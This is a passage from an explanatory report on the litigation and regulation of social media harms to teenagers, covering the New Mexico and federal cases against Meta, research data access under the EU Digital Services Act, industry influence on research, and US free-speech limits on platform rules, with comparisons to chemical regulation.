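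A New Mexico jury found against Meta on 24 March, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The state's attorney general had accused the company of misleading the public about safety and exposing children to sexual exploitation. The state could win on those claims without proving that Instagram makes teenagers depressed. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to AP's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

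The largest case ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it designed features to addict children, hid the danger and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to an advisory jury, whose verdict she would not have had to follow, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. That is about a month's revenue for Meta, which took in $201 billion in 2025, according to Ortutay (2026), *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge has approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal suit.

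The terms may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to a hard daily cap on children's time on Instagram and Facebook, pauses during use, and no push notifications during weekday school hours. It also promised age checks, stronger parental controls, limits on "like" counts, and controls on material about eating disorders and self-harm. European regulators are still trying to write several of these controls into law. The daily cap limits exposure, but the parties negotiated it rather than deriving it from a dose-response curve.

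### Why a verdict is not a scientific finding

A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and in California only nine of the twelve jurors need to agree. If they think there is a 55 per cent chance that Instagram injured the claimant, she wins in full. A scientist who was 55 per cent sure would call the question open and could wait for better evidence, but jurors have to decide on the evidence in front of them.

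The jury in Los Angeles had to decide both whether the companies had been careless and whether their platforms' design was a substantial factor in one woman's injury. Even if its verdict is right, it provides little evidence about how the platforms affect the average teenager.

Jurors' impressions of witnesses also count. The jurors did not find Mark Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. His credibility is relevant to whether the company behaved badly, but not to whether its app causes depression. Jurors also see the same news coverage as everyone else, and before the federal trial in August, no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*.

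Juries have been wrong about science before. In the early 1990s, American juries awarded millions of dollars to women who said that silicone breast implants had given them immune diseases, and the manufacturer Dow Corning went bankrupt in 1995. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that the implants caused such diseases. Settlements are even less informative about whether a product causes harm, because a company may settle to avoid a hostile jury or to keep its chief executive off the witness stand.

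Lawsuits can still produce evidence. They made Meta's Project Mercury public, and a settlement paid for the large West Virginia study of PFOA. In New Mexico, most of the money will go to treating young people. They may well need treatment, but it will not show whether Instagram made them ill.

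## What stands in a regulator's way

Lawsuits have made some of Meta's internal research public, but regulators can't rely on leaks and court orders for their evidence. They also need staff, and laws that survive legal challenges. Chemical regulators face most of the same obstacles, though usually in a milder form.

### Getting at the data

A toxicologist who distrusts a manufacturer's safety tests can buy the chemical and test it on rats, but nobody outside Meta can buy a copy of Instagram's recommender system. Platforms also run the best experiments, called A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a different version of its product and compares their behaviour with that of other users. *How the DSA can enable a public science* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) mentions one in which Twitter followed 5 per cent of its users worldwide for several years.

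Researchers outside the platforms have less access to data than they once did. X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). American states have done little about this. In *Roads Taken, Not Taken and Halted*, Mokrzycka (2025) reviewed bills from 37 states that followed the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory. The bills mostly took up the advisory's recommendations on privacy, access limits, teaching and research funding, and left out its recommendation to make companies share data with independent researchers.

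Europe has gone furthest. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two routes to the largest platforms' data. For public data, such as posts anyone can see, they apply to the platform. For anything else they apply to a government regulator, in a procedure that opened in October 2025:

1. The researchers describe the risk they want to study, the data they need and how they will protect it. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding.
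2. They apply through an online portal to a national regulator, either in their own country or in the country where the platform has its European base. Only the second can decide, and for most large platforms that means Ireland's.
3. The regulator normally has 80 working days. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data.
4. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Its commercial interests may affect how it provides the data but do not automatically justify a refusal.

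*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data researchers may request, including what individual users saw and the results of A/B tests on new features. A researcher could use the viewing data to count the dieting videos that a group of teenagers received. The test results might show what autoplay does without the need for a new trial.

Regulators had received 49 applications under the procedure by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

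In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 election was rejected after failing five of seven criteria. They could not even prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. But better paperwork won't solve every problem, because applicants must also explain why they need particular data, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that they may not know enough about a platform's records to do so. Companies have to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found the catalogues superficial.

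Researchers have had a right to access platforms' public data since 2023, and the Commission has enforced it with a fine once. It found that X had obstructed researchers with narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Platforms may not use high prices to keep researchers out, or contracts to stop them from collecting public posts automatically (scraping).

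Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has the power to demand data from platforms. In February 2026 it asked Meta, TikTok and X for figures that included how many users had seen harmful content, which is a form of exposure assessment. The companies challenged the request in the High Court and lost on 30 October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). In *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, Hudson (2026) calls the case the first legal test of this power. A British taskforce co-chaired by Amy Orben has proposed an independent body, set up by law, to vet researchers and manage their secure access to data (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026). The taskforce also wants to make it easier for users to donate their own data, as 103 TikTok users did for Griffiths and colleagues.

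### Letting outsiders run the tests

Article 40 does not oblige platforms to run new tests, so if Meta has never checked whether teenagers sleep better without autoplay, researchers have no results to request. While the Commission was drafting the access rules, Knott and colleagues proposed letting outside researchers run A/B tests on the platforms. Reviewers would choose the best proposals, much as public research funders do. Researchers would try each change in a simulation, then on the company's own evaluators, and finally on users who had explicitly agreed. An ethics committee would oversee the work. Researchers would receive only summaries for large groups, and they would not need the company's code because they would be measuring effects.

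The Commission did not adopt this. It would be a valuable addition because people with no stake in the answer could choose the question. But users who consent may differ from other users, as they did in Meta's 2020 trial. An ethics committee might let researchers remove dieting videos from girls' feeds but would be very unlikely to let them add more. Some tests would also have to assign whole schools or towns, rather than individual users, to measure the effects of friends' use.

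### A product that keeps changing

Studies of a social media feed, unlike studies of benzene, go out of date because the feed keeps changing. If 1 per cent of the factors that determine what people see changed every week, only about a fifth would be the same after three years. Chemical regulators have a related problem when a manufacturer replaces a banned substance with a chemically similar one, but the earlier findings still hold for the banned substance.

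A company may even change the product while researchers are studying it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during its study of the 2020 election with outside academics. The published papers did not mention them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to air filters fitted to factories only while someone measures the pollution. Meta may have had good reasons to calm Facebook during an election, but readers needed to know about the measures. The deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues took place around the same election, so it may have measured the benefit of leaving a version of the site with unusually little harmful content.

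The Commission's access rules call for companies to give approved researchers documentation such as changelogs, which are dated records of changes. These would help prevent misunderstandings and also let researchers use frequent changes as natural experiments. If researchers knew the day on which TikTok altered its notifications in Spain but not in Portugal, they could compare teenagers' sleep in the two countries before and after, as economists did with Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Regulators can also concentrate on features that change slowly. Infinite scroll has been common for more than a decade, so findings about it should stay relevant longer than findings about a ranking formula.

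Differences between users are harder to deal with. Even with perfect records of what each user saw last year, a regulator wouldn't know what the system will show the next user. The regulator can't inspect one feed and certify the rest, but it can set a rule for a feature the feeds share or limit a measured outcome.

### Who pays for the research

A company can shape science without faking anything, according to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues. It can publish favorable results and keep unfavorable ones private, or choose study designs that are unlikely to find harm. For example, Meta is giving four outside laboratories data on teenage users but forbidding them to request the specific posts those teenagers saw. If dieting posts harm teenagers, these studies will probably miss it.

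A company can also choose which researchers to fund. Suppose 50 researchers favour short trials, which tend to find small effects, and 50 favour long cohort studies, which tend to find larger ones. Each publishes one paper a year. If the company's grants let each researcher in the first group publish two, then two-thirds of the papers will report small effects, even though everyone has been honest and nobody has changed their mind.

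Tobacco companies drew attention away from cigarettes by paying for real research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues think technology companies do something similar when they fund studies of how users behave instead of how platforms work. They also object that benefits did not have to meet the same standard of evidence as harms. Meta's researchers once accepted a looser test of statistical significance than usual for a benefit to well-being, whereas the 2020 election study used a stricter one for possible harms. The stricter test was reasonable, since that study examined dozens of outcomes.

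*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20 per cent of the articles disclosed any such tie. Ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation, about average in mental health research, and rare in research on the dynamics of platforms.

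A tie does not prove bias, and the study defined ties so broadly that a Microsoft grant counts even if the paper is about Instagram. The study also cannot show whether the money changed what researchers studied or went to people who already studied it. The paper discloses that one of its own authors had been on a Meta grant in 2018. The gap between 49 and 20 per cent still matters, because readers cannot allow for a tie they don't know about.

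Chemical regulators depend even more on industry money, since manufacturers pay for most safety tests, but they learned to check the work. In the 1970s, American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for many manufacturers, had falsified results. Regulators then introduced rules on good laboratory practice that require laboratories to follow a written plan, keep their raw data and admit inspectors. Platform research has no equivalent rules. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues want independent ethics approval for company experiments, enforced disclosure, and laws that make companies at least list the experiments they run. Such a list would show how many studies a company had run and never published.

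### Free speech in American courts

Unlike a solvent manufacturer, a platform can argue that its product is speech, because selecting and arranging other people's work may be a form of expression. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from politicians they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case brought by technology trade groups, the majority took a similar view of Facebook's main feed, where the company applies its own standards about what to remove or demote. But the majority expressly left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to what users do. Feeds that rank posts purely by predicted engagement, the kind that worry public health writers most, come close to that description and so may have the weakest protection.

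If a law singles out speech for its content, the government must usually show that the law is necessary for a compelling purpose. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied this test to a California ban on selling violent video games to children. Psychologists had found correlations with small effects. The Court wanted a direct causal link, said that "ambiguous proof will not suffice", and struck down the ban. Most research on social media would fail the same test. The Constitution puts the burden of proof for such laws on the government, and a legislature cannot change that. If a law is neutral about content, the government needs only an important purpose and a reasonably close fit between the law and that purpose.

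Courts have reached mixed results on the laws that states have tried:

- **Addictive feeds.** California restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block this in general, because whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on how it works. It did block a requirement to hide "like" counts from children by default.
- **Age checks.** In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify age. Children have no right to see pornography, but they do have a right to most of what is on Instagram, and federal judges struck down age-check laws for social media in Arkansas and Ohio that spring. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for under-14s, which applies to platforms with features such as infinite scroll.
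- **Warning labels.** Governments can usually require a business to state facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring notices to young users about social media's effects on their brains and health.

Many of these rulings were preliminary, and higher courts may reverse them. They suggest that a rule about autoplay is more likely to survive in court than a rule about dieting videos, and that a required label is vulnerable to legal challenge while scientists disagree about the harm. Chemical makers have used the same argument against labels. In 2023 an appeals court stopped California from requiring a cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators did not think it caused cancer.

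Requiring a risk assessment can itself be unconstitutional. In 2024 an appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, because it made them give opinions about other people's speech. A chemical company could not use that defence to avoid reporting on a solvent.

Politicians may gain from a law even if a court blocks it. Mokrzycka calls a measure a "placebo policy" if governments adopt it at least partly to show that they are doing something. She thinks many restrictions on children's use of social media risk being placebo policies, but acknowledges that it is hard to know what legislators intended.

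European law also protects expression, but the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict it for reasons that include protecting health. A restriction needs a clear legal basis and must be proportionate to its aim, so judges weigh the evidence of harm against the burden on speech and don't start with a strong presumption against laws about content. The DSA already requires large platforms to offer at least one recommender system that does not use profiling, and to write the kind of risk assessment that the American court blocked, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. A ban based on weak evidence could still fail in Europe, because children also have rights to information.

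### Borders and retaliation

Customs officers can stop a drum of solvent at a port, but social media feeds do not pass through customs. Governments can still punish a company that has offices and advertisers in their territory. The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026) notes that Meta provides Facebook and Instagram to the whole EU through one Irish subsidiary, which regulators can fine. Smaller sites are harder to punish. When Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

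The bigger companies have the support of the United States government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. In December, after the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers, American trade officials threatened European service companies such as Spotify and SAP. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four campaigners from entering the United States. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) notes that platform owners have also used their own platforms to attack the law as censorship.

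Such threats can work. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The threats have not stopped the EU, which in 2026 accused TikTok and Meta of harmful design and proposed two further laws. But the Commission has yet to fine either company over those accusations, and outsiders can't tell how much fear of tariffs has slowed it.

Governments also have trade disputes over chemicals. In 1999 the United States put tariffs on European goods worth about $117 million a year, after the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the EU had banned hormone-treated beef without an adequate risk assessment. Two years later the WTO upheld France's ban on asbestos against a challenge from Canada, because the evidence of harm was overwhelming. A regulator with good evidence could therefore defend its rules at the WTO. The threats over platform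 rules were made outside the WTO system, so better evidence about Instagram would not necessarily end them.

### Staff, tests and records

The European Chemicals Agency has about 600 staff and deals with more than 20,000 substances. In early 2025 the Commission had fewer than 150 people enforcing the DSA. It has fewer subjects to oversee, about 25 very large platforms and search engines, but each platform combines many products, changes constantly and belongs to a company that can afford excellent lawyers. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both argued in court that the strictest rules did not apply to them, lost, and appealed. In July 2026 Meta asked an Irish court to halt inquiries into its feeds that the Irish regulator had opened in May.

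That regulator also handles most applications for researcher access. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn colleagues that a careless application takes up space in a long queue.

The largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for their own supervision, which the DSA caps at 0.05 per cent of worldwide profit. For Meta, which made a profit of $62 billion in 2024, the cap would be about $31 million. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had calculated the fee. In September 2025 a European court agreed that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure, but left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this.

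Chemical regulators can also order a company to run a particular test according to a published protocol. The closest equivalent in the DSA is the annual audit, which each large platform hires an outside firm to conduct. Knott and colleagues note that the audit rules allow experiments, but nobody has yet agreed on a standard experiment for auditors to run. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, the journalists Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the resulting documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their publication built an AI tool to search them.

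The United States has no federal agency for platforms. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it has no list of required safety tests. Creating an agency would not be enough. EPA has all the powers that platform regulators lack, yet it has ordered few tests in recent years and has ended IRIS, its toxicity programme.

### The cycle of slow science

Several of these obstacles reinforce one another. Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which underfunded research produces late evidence, late evidence leads to weak rules, and weak rules give companies little reason to fund research. Matias adds in the University of Cambridge account that some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety work without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research that would provide it. Pierri and colleagues found a smaller cycle among academics, who often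 need data to win a grant but need a grant to pay for the long process of getting data.

A company can be acting quite rationally in all this. Suppose a study of autoplay costs £5 million. There is a 30 per cent chance that it will find harm and lead to a rule costing the company £100 million, and a 70 per cent chance that it will reassure everyone, which is worth £10 million in goodwill. The expected cost of doing the study is

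$$5 + (0.3 \times 100) - (0.7 \times 10) = £28 \text{ million}$$

and ignorance costs nothing. If the law instead imposed the rule until the company produced a study, ignorance would cost £100 million and the company would pay for the research. REACH's "no data, no market" works this way, and minimum viable evidence is a gentler version. The company would then have a reason to design a study that finds nothing, so the law would also need fixed protocols and outside checks.

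A $17 billion settlement makes harm expensive even where rules are weak. But lawsuits also discourage companies from doing their own studies, which can become evidence against them. According to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, four Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta has said that any deletions of data were to protect children's privacy. A legal duty to run certain studies would override such advice.

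### What a statute could change

Legislators could deal with the shortage of data and money without first deciding whether Instagram is harmful. They could require companies to keep old versions of their ranking systems, list their experiments and let approved outsiders run some. A levy could pay for independent research and for a regulator's staff. Much of this is routine for medicines or chemicals, though American companies would probably challenge some reporting duties as compelled speech.

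An ordinary statute cannot override the First Amendment, but legislators can write rules about design instead of content and apply them to features for which there is evidence of harm. A government also cannot remove another government's tariffs by passing a law. Since 2023, an EU law has allowed the bloc to retaliate against economic coercion, which may deter some threats but risks a trade war.

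A statute could slow changes to platforms by requiring approval for every important update, as medicines regulators do for drugs. That would give researchers time to catch up, but it would also delay improvements. The law would therefore need an exception for urgent fixes, such as removing a feature that a company has just discovered is helping blackmailers.
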